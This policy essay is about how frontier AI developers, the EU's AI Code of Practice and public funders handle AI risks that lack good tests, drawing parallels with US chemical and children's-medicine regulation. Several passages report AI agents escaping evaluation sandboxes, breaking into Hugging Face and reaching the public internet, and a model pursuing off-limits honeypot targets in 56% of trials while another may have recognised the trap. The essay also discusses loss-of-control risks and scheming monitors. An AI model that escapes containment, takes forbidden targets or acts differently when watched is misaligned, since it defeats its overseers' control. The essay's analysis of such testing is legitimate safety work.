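Judgement can lead to tests. After deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, OpenAI ran a benchmark on which the model scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. While working through them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

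The Hugging Face break-in also led OpenAI to build, within two months, a test for behaviour that it did not track. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had escaped and added tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of the trials. Astra never did, although it may have recognised the trap. Here qualitative evidence led to a measurement, which counts against the idea that the two compete.

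As its models became too capable for the tests for automated research, Anthropic relied more on judgement and argument, and its policy allows this to continue. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but sets no deadline for a better test. A well-written report could make the need for that test seem less urgent, especially to readers who see only the word "low".

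The difference may depend on what happens when evidence is missing. Under a measurability requirement, a developer with no test has fewer duties than one with a test, so it gains little by building one. If missing evidence counts as a raised risk, as in the illustration, the developer can reduce its duties by finding out more. That would reverse the incentive behind the measurability circle, as long as the developer can't lower the rating with a written argument alone.

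Not every risk will have a test. The harm from manipulation depends heavily on how many people it reaches, so a panel might still need to read misuse reports even after every test of persuasion has been perfected.

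## Legal duties to assess risks before good tests exist

A law can break the measurability circle by setting the list of risks first. Developers must then assess every risk on the list with the best methods available, so they have to work on missing tests and can't leave out a risk because it lacks one. The European Union has taken this approach to AI since 2025. The United States has a much longer record with chemicals and children's medicines, where similar circles arose decades earlier.

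### The European list

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which come specifically from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission. In its chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

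- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse
- loss of control over a model, for example because it deceives people, copies itself or seeks power
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do

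OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track manipulation, nuclear weapons or most of what the Code calls loss of control. The experts who drafted the Code knew the science was limited for some of these risks. One of its recitals calls for precaution where data are too scarce or poor for a full assessment.

Signatories must also search for systemic risks beyond these four. They start from broad types, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and consider examples including privacy, discrimination and the concentration of power. A risk has to meet the Act's definition of "systemic", but nobody has to show that a test for it exists. Signatories must consider factors that a capability evaluation would not measure, such as how many people use the model and how many malicious actors might want to use it.

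### From a named risk to a measurable tier

Suppose that a signatory has no good test for harmful manipulation. Before it puts a new model on the market, it has to work through these steps:

1. Write scenarios in which the harm could happen.
2. Gather information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from research, past incidents or expert panels.
3. Evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for behaviour nobody expected.
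4. Model how the harm would come about, and estimate how likely and how severe it is.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for weaknesses in the evaluations.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead. It also has to monitor the model after release.

The estimate may be qualitative. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable scores, as well as a matrix with probability rated "unlikely" and impact rated "high". A developer without numbers therefore still has to estimate the risk.

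The rules for deciding what is acceptable are stricter. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four named risks.

| Requirement | The four named risks | Other systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Always | If the developer's own search identifies the risk |
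| Model evaluations | At least state of the art | At least state of the art |
| Estimate of probability and severity | In words or numbers | In words or numbers |
| Measurable tiers | Always | Unless tiers don't suit the risk |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a risk off its list if OpenAI can't measure it. But the Code already lists manipulation, so signatories have to find something about it to measure.

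The Code's glossary doesn't define "measurable", so people could disagree about what counts, as they could with OpenAI's criterion. A tier such as "changes more minds than professional canvassers in a controlled experiment" would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a written description would qualify if a panel of experts had to apply it.

The evaluations must also have "external validity", meaning their results represent how a model behaves outside the test. A developer may show this by, for example, documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. That is much easier than showing that scores correspond to real danger, so the Code doesn't require a fully validated evaluation, which nobody could provide for most of the risks on its list.

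The Code also requires evaluation teams to have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The experts consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The company must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. For nuclear weapons, where secrecy is the main obstacle, the experts suggest methods such as "proxy evaluations for classified materials".

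### A voluntary code and a binding law

The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that it is adequate for that purpose. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice. Meta still has to obey the Act, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal obligations.

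The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Developers therefore did most of their work so far on the four risks before anyone could fine them for doing too little.

### Tests or only a mention?

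OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It names manipulation as a systemic risk but contains no tiers for it, although the Code requires them for this risk. OpenAI's view that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand does not exempt it from this requirement, because signatories must do both.

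OpenAI may still be keeping its commitment, because signatories send their full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and may remove sensitive material from the public version. In the passage on manipulation, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but the public version describes no such tier. The full version may describe one. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems to fall short of the Code, but only the AI Office can check.

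OpenAI would also struggle to argue that there is no state of the art to apply. Google was already testing manipulation on human participants in 2025, and METR (2025) published a model framework for signatories that sets capability-based tiers for all four risks, including manipulation.

Among the other signatories, Google has a threshold for manipulation, and xAI assesses it in at least one system card. Anthropic follows the same two-document pattern as OpenAI. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't cover manipulation, but its separate Frontier Compliance Framework does. Anthropic published that framework in December 2025 to comply with a California law on catastrophic risks.

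This pattern is difficult to explain without the law. Two companies left manipulation out of the policies they designed for themselves but included it in the documents they wrote for regulators. Google is a weaker example because, although it added its threshold two months after the experts published the Code, its researchers had been working on manipulation since at least 2024.

The duty has therefore probably led more developers to list manipulation as a risk, but there is less evidence that it has led them to create tests. Google's large experiments may have resulted more from its earlier research than from the Code, and a company's statement that it assesses manipulation doesn't show how well it does so. OpenAI, the developer with the most obvious gap, still described its approach as exploratory ten months after the Code appeared.

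### Chemicals: evidence before testing

American chemicals law was circular in a much purer way. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk to people or the environment. But the Act didn't require companies to supply data on toxicity and exposure. According to *Chemical Regulation*, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the EPA had to demonstrate that a chemical posed certain risks before it could ask for the data that would help show those risks.

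Companies didn't have to test new chemicals before submitting them for review, unless the EPA had issued a specific rule. GAO reported in 2005 that companies generally didn't do so, and concluded that the reviews gave only limited assurance of identifying risks before a chemical went on sale.

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that officials had selected less than 1% of more than 60,000 chemicals for testing, and that the EPA had complete test data for six. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that the EPA had received results for 22 chemicals, assessed 13 of them and judged three to be dangerous. By 2006, according to GAO, the EPA had used its powers to require tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979.

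Many of the other chemicals were no doubt harmless. But the auditors noted in 1990 that officials had never listed the chemicals that *didn't* need testing, so nobody could tell which chemicals experts considered safe and which they hadn't looked at. Readers of a safety framework have the same problem with risks it doesn't mention.

A better law would have solved only part of the problem. Besides the burden of proof, the auditors blamed poor attendance at the committee that recommended chemicals for testing, and the agency was slow to assess even the results it had.

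Voluntary testing filled part of the gap. The EPA set up a programme in which companies offered data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. This covered far more chemicals than the agency's orders had, which suggests that some testing happens without a legal duty. However, companies with the most worrying products have the most reason not to volunteer. The industry hadn't agreed to provide data for more than 200 of the high-volume chemicals, and the EPA had little power to make it do so.

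Congress amended the Act in 2016, giving the EPA more authority to review both existing and new chemicals, as HSToday reports. The agency can now order the tests it needs for a review without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. This ended the law's circular requirement, but the reform didn't provide the staff to use the new powers. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since the reform, partly because it had planned its workforce badly.

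The EU could run into the same problem. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

The AI Office does have far fewer cases to handle. More than 40,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States, whereas the drafters assumed their chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the drafters warned that the number of companies could rise if the Commission didn't update this threshold. Hundreds of models could pass it within a few years.

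### Medicines for children: a reward and an order

Drug companies long tested most new medicines only on adults. Trials in children are harder to justify ethically and the market is smaller, so a company that could already sell a drug for adults had little reason to test it in children. Excluding children from trials was meant to protect them, but doctors still had to treat sick children and often guessed a dose from the adult one, which exposed children to untested doses in ordinary care.

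According to the US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA, more than 80% of approved drugs had no specific information for children on their labels before 1997. Congress passed an incentive law that year and followed it with two more laws that work in different ways:

| | Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (2002) | Pediatric Research Equity Act (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in children | Voluntary | Mandatory |
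| Reward for the company | Six more months of exclusive sales | None |
| Uses that the studies can cover | May go beyond the approved ones | Only the approved ones |
| Drugs for rare diseases | Included | Mostly exempt, except for some cancer drugs |

The two laws complement each other, as FDA slides show. A company must study a drug in children for the use it wants to sell, and can earn extra months without competition by also studying other uses. The reward costs the government little up front, but patients and insurers pay more because cheaper copies arrive later.

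The FDA has since announced that 1,000 drugs and biological medicines have had information on use in children added to their labels, and it attributes these changes to the laws. The number of different products may be somewhat lower, because the agency's running count includes each change separately and FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* notes that one product may have several.

Some label changes tell doctors that a study in children found no benefit or raised a safety concern, which is just as useful to know as that a drug works. The mandated studies have often been years late, so a legal duty to test doesn't guarantee a timely answer.

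Medicines for rare diseases offer a rough comparison, since the mandate mostly exempts them. *FDA to Congress* (Brennan, 2019) reports that more than a third of the approved rare-disease uses relevant to children still needed more information about children on the label, which suggests that exemptions leave gaps. But nearly two thirds had enough information without a general mandate, perhaps because many rare diseases begin in childhood and companies would have tested those drugs on children anyway.

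### When nobody knows which test to order

Both American cases support the central idea behind the Code. Regulators ordered very few tests when the law required evidence of danger before companies had to test, and the information on labels grew substantially when the law required or rewarded studies in a neglected group. But neither case shows that a legal duty can create a testing method.

The EPA knew how to find out whether a chemical was toxic, because toxicologists had accepted procedures for exposing animals or cells to it at several doses and recording the damage. Drug companies knew how to run clinical trials, though they had to adapt them to children of different ages. In both cases, somebody needed to order, pay for and carry out a known kind of study.

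A regulator could reasonably order tests for some AI risks today. Researchers can measure how well a model persuades people in conversation, and the UK's AI Security Institute has built tasks that test the separate parts of autonomous replication. But nobody has a test that closely tracks the chance of a model swinging an election, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can rule out dangerous behaviour by an autonomous system. An order to test for these risks might not produce useful results.

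Test results also stay useful for longer in the older fields. A chemical doesn't change, so a sound toxicity study from 1985 may still be useful now. AI developers replace their models within months, and the tests go out of date with them. A legal duty to assess AI risks therefore has to include funding for maintaining tests as well as building them.

The Code partly allows for this. It requires state-of-the-art methods, so the duty becomes more demanding as the science improves. Until then, a developer can use scenarios, expert panels and qualitative estimates. It still can't ignore a risk, but if the best existing method is poor, it can comply by using that method.

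Regulators can also help develop methods. The FDA worked on research and infrastructure as well as enforcement when it carried out the laws on children's medicines. This work is easier for an agency that has reviewed drugs for decades than for the AI Office, which didn't exist before 2024.

### Token tests

A company that must test for a risk may choose the cheapest test that satisfies the regulator. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers could encourage this. For example, a developer could count the manipulative phrases in its model's replies. The count is cheap, reproducible and measurable, but Google's experiments suggest that it is a poor predictor of whether a model changes people's minds.

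Developers can also game the tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers set their own level of acceptable risk. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and a developer could meet that rule by setting the tier so high that no model will reach it for years. It could then truthfully report that its model was below that tier. Such a mandate might do harm by giving false assurance.

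The usual reply is that a bad test is better than none because other people can criticise it. Signatories must give the AI Office all the evaluation results that bear on the risk, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The Office may ask for more. If a developer had only counted phrases, an official who read the samples could ask why it hadn't measured whether anyone changed their mind, and point to a competitor that had.

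Developers also have to fix their tiers in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that this stops them from using discretion close to a release, when the pressure to go ahead is greatest. They can still choose a lenient tier at the start, but they have to justify the choice in writing, and they can't quietly raise the tier later because every update to the framework needs a changelog.

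Whether this reply succeeds depends partly on who reads the documents. The AI Office sees the details, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outside researchers might never learn that a test was a token one. An understaffed regulator might not notice either, or might accept the test because it had no better one to suggest. The duty to bring in external evaluators offers some protection, but a company could avoid it by concluding too readily that nobody suitable was available.

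Token compliance is also more likely for risks such as manipulation and loss of control, where experts still disagree about what a good test would look like, because a weak test is harder to tell from an honest first attempt. A regulator needs little expertise to see that a five-question quiz is an inadequate test of hacking ability when competitors test their models on real browsers. For the less understood risks, regulators could ask the developer how the test could be improved, then ask at the next annual review of its framework whether it has made any of those improvements. A developer that submits the same weak test two years in a row, with no new evidence of its validity, is probably not trying to improve it.

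## Paying for evaluation research on excluded risks

A legal duty to use the best available test doesn't produce a better one. Somebody has to pay for the research, but the companies with the most money and the best access to models have weak reasons to do it.

### Why developers and outsiders build too few tests

A published test for manipulation or replication is what economists call a public good. One developer can use it without limiting its use by others, and whoever built it can't easily make users pay. Each developer can therefore gain by waiting for another to build it.

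Suppose a test costs $3 million to build. It would save each of five developers $1 million by helping them avoid an embarrassing incident, and prevent $20 million in harm to the public. The test is worth $25 million in total, but no developer would spend $3 million to save $1 million. The five could solve this by contributing $600,000 each.

Now suppose each developer also sees a 5% chance that the test will delay its next model, at a cost of $40 million. The expected cost of delay is then $2 million, so each developer would end up $1 million worse off even if it got the test for free. Society would still gain $12 million after all costs, and probably more, because some of a delayed developer's lost sales go to its rivals. A grant would pay for building this test, but it wouldn't make any developer want to run it.

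Companies pay for tests of abilities their customers care about. Cisco built its own benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Nobody has a similar commercial reason to measure whether a model would resist being shut down.

Publishing a test also makes it less useful, because AI companies can train their models on it. A Cisco scientist told Axios that this may be happening if every model scores 95% on a benchmark. Whoever built the test could keep the questions secret and charge for each use, but buyers would then struggle to check whether the test was any good.

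Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit. Larger tests also need more computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." A researcher who depends on that goodwill has a reason to avoid studying risks that a company would prefer not to examine.

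Even a tracked risk can be expensive to test. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose most of its value as a test once the software's maker fixed it.

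### The European Commission's tender

In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for work to help its AI Office enforce the AI Act. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, SamuelK (2025), who advises companies on EU procurement, gives the amount for each of the tender's six lots.

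| Lot | Amount | OpenAI's treatment of the nearest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | €1.8 million | Chemical and biological tracked, the others a Research Category |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Tracked |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Mostly Research Categories |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Excluded |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | Excluded |
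| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Useful for several risks |

The lots for loss of control, manipulation and sociotechnical risks add up to €4.2 million, or 46% of the total. The Commission spends slightly more on risks that OpenAI mostly excludes than on weapons and hacking.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar tasks for the five lots on specific risks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each harm could happen and to set thresholds. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. They also brief the Office on new models and incidents, and run larger studies on request, including trials that measure how much a model helps people.

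This is a good match for what OpenAI's excluded risks lack. OpenAI's current public frameworks have no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI stopped tracking most of Model Autonomy because the threat models were immature. A grant that paid only for test questions would have provided neither the missing tiers nor more mature threat models.

However, the new tests will be private to the Commission. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it may also prevent OpenAI from adopting the tests. The Commission could then have a good test for manipulation while OpenAI still truthfully said that it had none. That matters less if the Commission acts on the results itself, since the AI Act allows it to demand safeguards or restrict a model.

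A group led by the safety research organisation FAR.AI won the first lot and will work on it for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028. If the manipulation lot also runs for three years, it provides about €400,000 a year. That would pay for some experiments, but it must also cover workshops, briefings and any urgent studies the Office requests.

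### British grants

The UK's AI Security Institute has run three grant programmes, and they differ in how closely they follow developers' lists.

The UK government's Systemic Safety Grants are for risks that arise when people use AI throughout society, for example in hospitals or financial markets. Frontier safety frameworks mostly leave these risks out. The government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the total funding at £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase, and listed deepfakes and unexpected failures as possible subjects.

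The programme received more than 300 applications. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82, and the AI Security Institute funded 20. Many more researchers were willing to work on these subjects than the institute funded, which suggests that a lack of money partly explains the shortage of research, though not every shortlisted project would have succeeded.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million. According to the institute's *Grants* page, universities and non-profit organisations can receive between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, so the fund would support 25 projects at the maximum grant. Its subjects include cyber-attacks and other misuse, which overlap with OpenAI's tracked risks, but also failures in critical systems. Researchers may propose other topics.

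Applicants have to propose research that would not happen without the money. The condition makes sense for anyone trying to break the measurability circle, because paying for work that a developer would have done anyway adds nothing. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. This protects public money, but a project can reach every milestone and still produce a test that doesn't predict harm.

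The Alignment Project is the largest of the three, with more than £15 million, and offers up to £1 million per project for research on preventing AI systems from behaving dangerously. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. The subject is close to Undermining Safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't track. But much of the money is for methods of controlling and monitoring models, and better control methods don't necessarily show how dangerous an uncontrolled model would be.

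A later version of the institute's page, copied by the grants directory Granted AI, shows all three programmes closed to applications. Tests lose validity when nobody maintains them, so a test for a risk funded by a single round of grants may stay valid for only a year or two.

### Money from developers and philanthropists

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a shared fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded. Philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, also contribute. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at more than $10 million since October 2023. Competing companies can evidently share the cost of a public good, at least on this scale.

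The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants, in April 2024, paid researchers whom the fund had approached to develop new ways of evaluating models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supports only research on models already deployed and promises to make the results public. Researchers can study a deployed model without special access, but their work can't delay that model's release, and they may have to work with a version that refuses dangerous requests. Developers can still use the resulting tests on their next model.

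In December 2025 the fund announced 11 more grants, worth over $5 million in total, chosen from more than 100 proposals. It had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Four of the project titles listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mention biological or cyber threats, and several other projects probably concern them too. Apollo Research received money for monitors that detect scheming, and two projects study groups of AI agents. None of the titles mentions persuasion or synthetic content, although the fund had asked for proposals on synthetic content.

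Anthropic followed its own list more closely when, in July 2024, it began paying outside organisations to build tests. Digital Trends reported that Anthropic said at the time that demand for good safety evaluations was "outpacing the supply". AI News' *Anthropic's New Initiative for Developing AI Model Evaluations* reports that the company's highest priorities included tests for the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as tests of hacking. Two other areas, tools for building tests and broader measures of capability and safety, left more room for risks outside the policy.

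OpenAI invites outsiders to test its models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their assessments as confirming or adding evidence to the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI also hopes they will protect it against blind spots. Such testing can improve the evidence on a tracked risk, but if OpenAI makes no claim about a risk, the assessors have nothing to confirm.

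| Programme | Tracked risks covered | Excluded risks covered | What it mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission tender | Biology, chemistry, hacking | Loss of control, manipulation, sociotechnical and nuclear risks | Threat models and tests |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | Few | Deepfakes, failures of deployed systems | Understanding risks and reducing them |
| UK Challenge Fund | Hacking and other misuse | Failures of critical systems | Research on safeguards and tests |
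| UK Alignment Project | Few | Dangerous behaviour by models | Control and monitoring |
| AI Safety Fund | Biology, hacking | Scheming, groups of agents | Tests, monitors and trials |
| Anthropic's initiative | Risks in Anthropic's own policy | Possibly some, through its broader areas | Tests |

The table uses OpenAI's list, except in the last row. A different developer's list would change it, since Google, for example, tracks manipulation.

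### Research capacity without a list

Governments could also pay for people and institutions without naming the risks in advance. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen policies for producing more evidence about AI, and they deliberately don't tie any of them to particular risks. A few would directly increase the capacity for research:

- Governments would create institutes to research risks and evaluate AI systems.
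- Developers would have to commission independent risk assessments and publish what access the assessors had, how they worked and what they found.
- Developers would have to document any "safe harbour" policy they have, meaning a promise not to punish outsiders who test their models in good faith.

Most of the others require developers to document their work, including how much computing power they use and how they monitor their models after release. That costs the public little and gives outside researchers more to study.

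When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Canada, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States already had an institute, but none fully required independent risk assessments. Most of the governments had therefore created organisations that could test models, but had not guaranteed that these organisations would have models to test.

A research mandate that does not list specific risks avoids leaving out an important one, but the institute still has to choose what to study. An institute with ten biologists and no psychologists will probably test for biological weapons risks, even if its mandate allows other work.

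### Reserved budgets, levies, prizes and purchases

Governments and developers could pay for evaluation research in several other ways, most of which have precedents in other fields. These funding methods differ mainly in who chooses the risks and what counts as success.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the risks | How success is judged |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved share of a developer's evaluation budget | The developer, or an outside panel | Auditors check the spending, and reviewers check the tests |
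| Levy on developers | The public body that spends the money | The body's reviewers assess each project |
| Prize | The sponsor | Judges apply criteria published in advance |
| Purchase commitment | The buyers | Independent reviewers check that the test meets a stated standard |
| Guaranteed model access | The researchers | Other researchers examine the results |

**A reserved share** would require a developer to spend, say, 10% of its evaluation budget on risks it doesn't track. The developer already has the staff, models and computing power, so work could begin quickly. But it could relabel existing work, choose an excluded risk on which it expected reassuring results, or shrink the obligation by cutting its whole evaluation budget. Basing the share on training spending instead would remove the incentive to cut the evaluation budget, and an outside panel could choose the risks.

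A levy would address the problem of developers waiting for others to pay, because every large developer would have to contribute. There is a precedent for charging an industry for the cost of regulating it, since American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since the 1990s. But such fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies, which is a reason to set them by law for several years at a time.

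The levy would also need a threshold to decide which developers pay. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for paperwork duties based on cost or computing power, but a levy threshold would need more care because a mistake would cost a company money.

A prize pays only for success, which suits a sponsor who doesn't know which approach will work. But success is hard to define when nobody can observe the catastrophe. A sponsor could get around this by using an expensive study as the answer key. It might measure how much several models help novices in a laboratory trial, keep the results secret, and reward the team whose cheap test best predicts which models helped the most. For manipulation, the answer key could be experiments on how people behave weeks after talking to a model. The sponsor would have to pay for the study as well as the prize, and teams without savings might be unable to compete.

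A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The vaccine makers knew they would have paying customers if they expanded production.

The main attraction for AI tests is that the payments continue as long as the test works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team spends $3 million developing a test. Each run costs the team $100,000 and a buyer pays $250,000, so the team earns $150,000 per run. If five developers each test two models a year, the team earns $1.5 million a year and recovers its money in two years. If models outgrow the test after one year, the team loses $1.5 million. For the team to break even in one year, buyers would have to promise $400,000 per run.

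Developers who bought the tests would be poor judges of whether those tests met the standard, since they would benefit from lenient ones. They also have little reason to buy a test for a risk they don't have to assess. A purchase commitment would therefore work best alongside a duty like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, or with a government as the buyer.

**Guaranteed access** would give qualified researchers a right to use a model, including a version that rarely refuses, with enough time and computing power to test it properly. The EU already gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. A similar right would help with the problem Chan described, because researchers would no longer need a company's goodwill to get access.

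Access is the most useful of the five for outsiders who already have a promising test. It does little for a risk that no one is researching, and a formal right to access would be of little use if the company allowed only a few queries a day. For tests that could delay a model's release, access would also have to begin before the release, when companies have the most to lose.

No single arrangement deals with every cause of underfunding. Researchers need both salaries, which a levy can fund, and access to models, which it doesn't provide. Combining a levy with model access would probably do more for an excluded risk than expanding either one alone.

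### Risks that money may not make measurable

More spending won't necessarily produce a valid test. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about ruling out dangerous behaviour in autonomous systems would apply even to a well-funded laboratory.

Researchers at the AI Office and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre say that some evaluations provide better insight into risks but need more time, data, computing power or access. Their account of this trade-off helps to separate paying for more thorough versions of an existing evaluation from paying to invent a new type. They draw each type of evaluation as a curve, with more thorough versions at different points. Using more samples moves a tester along the same curve, while inventing a new type of evaluation creates another curve, which might give more insight for the same effort.

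For a risk like replication, running more attempts at the existing tasks might only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The money would be better spent on developing a new method, even though the researchers might fail. A funder could begin with several small projects, decide in advance what result would justify a larger one, and stop if none achieves it. A well-documented failure is also useful, because it gives a developer a better reason to call a risk unmeasurable than the fact that nobody has tried to measure it.

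### Funders that follow the same list

Funders might pay for tests of the risks that developers already track, because they are familiar and have experts who know how to apply for grants. SecureBio (2026) announced that its work for the European Commission was its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the United States. Funding the same specialists is efficient if the two governments share results, but it doesn't support evaluations of risks that have no such specialists.

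Who controls the money also matters. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, originally ran the AI Safety Fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum was founded by companies that a new test could embarrass. This doesn't show that they steer the grants, and the award to Apollo is some evidence that they don't. But the concern extends beyond this fund. Casper and colleagues cite research that found most academic computer scientists had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

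The best reply to this objection is that public funders in Europe and Britain have not just copied OpenAI's list. The Commission gave manipulation and loss of control their own lots, following the risks in its Code of Practice, and Britain put more money into its Alignment Project than into its Challenge Fund.

Funders have their own lists, however. A risk missing from both the developers' frameworks and the Code would have to compete for funding under the sociotechnical lot or an open British call, if one reopened. Funders could set aside a small part of each programme for risks missing from all the major frameworks, and let reviewers from outside AI judge the proposals.

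### Tests that spread dangerous knowledge

A test for a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. To check whether a model can fix a failed step in making a virus, testers need to write down the correct fix. A public collection of such questions and answers might help people who want to make a virus, and a company could train a model on it. Training on the tasks in a replication test could likewise teach a model to replicate itself.

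Running the tests carries risks too. In 2026 OpenAI reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations and reached the public internet. This could happen in more places if researchers had a right of access, so that right should come with secure computers and staff who know how to contain a model.

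The danger of publishing evaluation research varies a lot between risks. Publishing a manipulation experiment may teach a campaigner something about persuasion, but it won't supply a missing step in building a weapon. A funder can also publish the method and scores while keeping the dangerous details private, though outsiders then can't fully check whether the test is valid. Giving the complete material to a few independent reviewers and publishing their conclusions would partly solve this problem.

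### What a funder could publish

Funders usually announce how much they spent and whom they paid. To show that a programme moved a risk towards tracking, they would need to publish a record that begins before the research does:

- the criterion that keeps the risk out of a named developer's framework
- the best existing test and the evidence for its validity
- the developer's written answer when the funder asks what evidence would be enough to start tracking the risk

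Knowing why a developer excluded a risk could prevent a wasted grant. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Research on deaths or economic damage from manipulation might have answered that objection, but a better measure of whether people changed their minds would not have.

After the grant, the funder could publish how well the test predicted the results of a more realistic study, even if it predicted them badly. It could also report what each run costs, how soon the test became too easy for the best models, and which developers used it before releasing a model. It could then record any change a developer made to its framework and the reason for it.

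OpenAI similarly wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test was designed to examine and to share the evidence that the result is valid. One of its example claims is that a model could plausibly produce a certain capability. To satisfy the measurability criterion, researchers would also need evidence that the capability closely tracks the potential for severe harm, which is usually harder to get.

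Even a complete record wouldn't prove that the grant led the developer to track the risk, since the developer might have done so anyway. A funder could roughly estimate the grant's effect by also following proposals that narrowly missed out. The AI Security Institute did not fund 62 of the projects it shortlisted for its Systemic Safety Grants. If similar projects just above and just below the cut-off produced equally good tests within three years, the funding probably had little effect. If most of the unfunded projects never happened, that would support the claim that excluded risks lack tests because they lack investment.

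Getting the developer to say what would be enough may be the hardest part. Autonomous replication would be a good risk to ask about, because a test already exists and OpenAI has said it might respond by tracking the risk, but not which result would lead it to do so.
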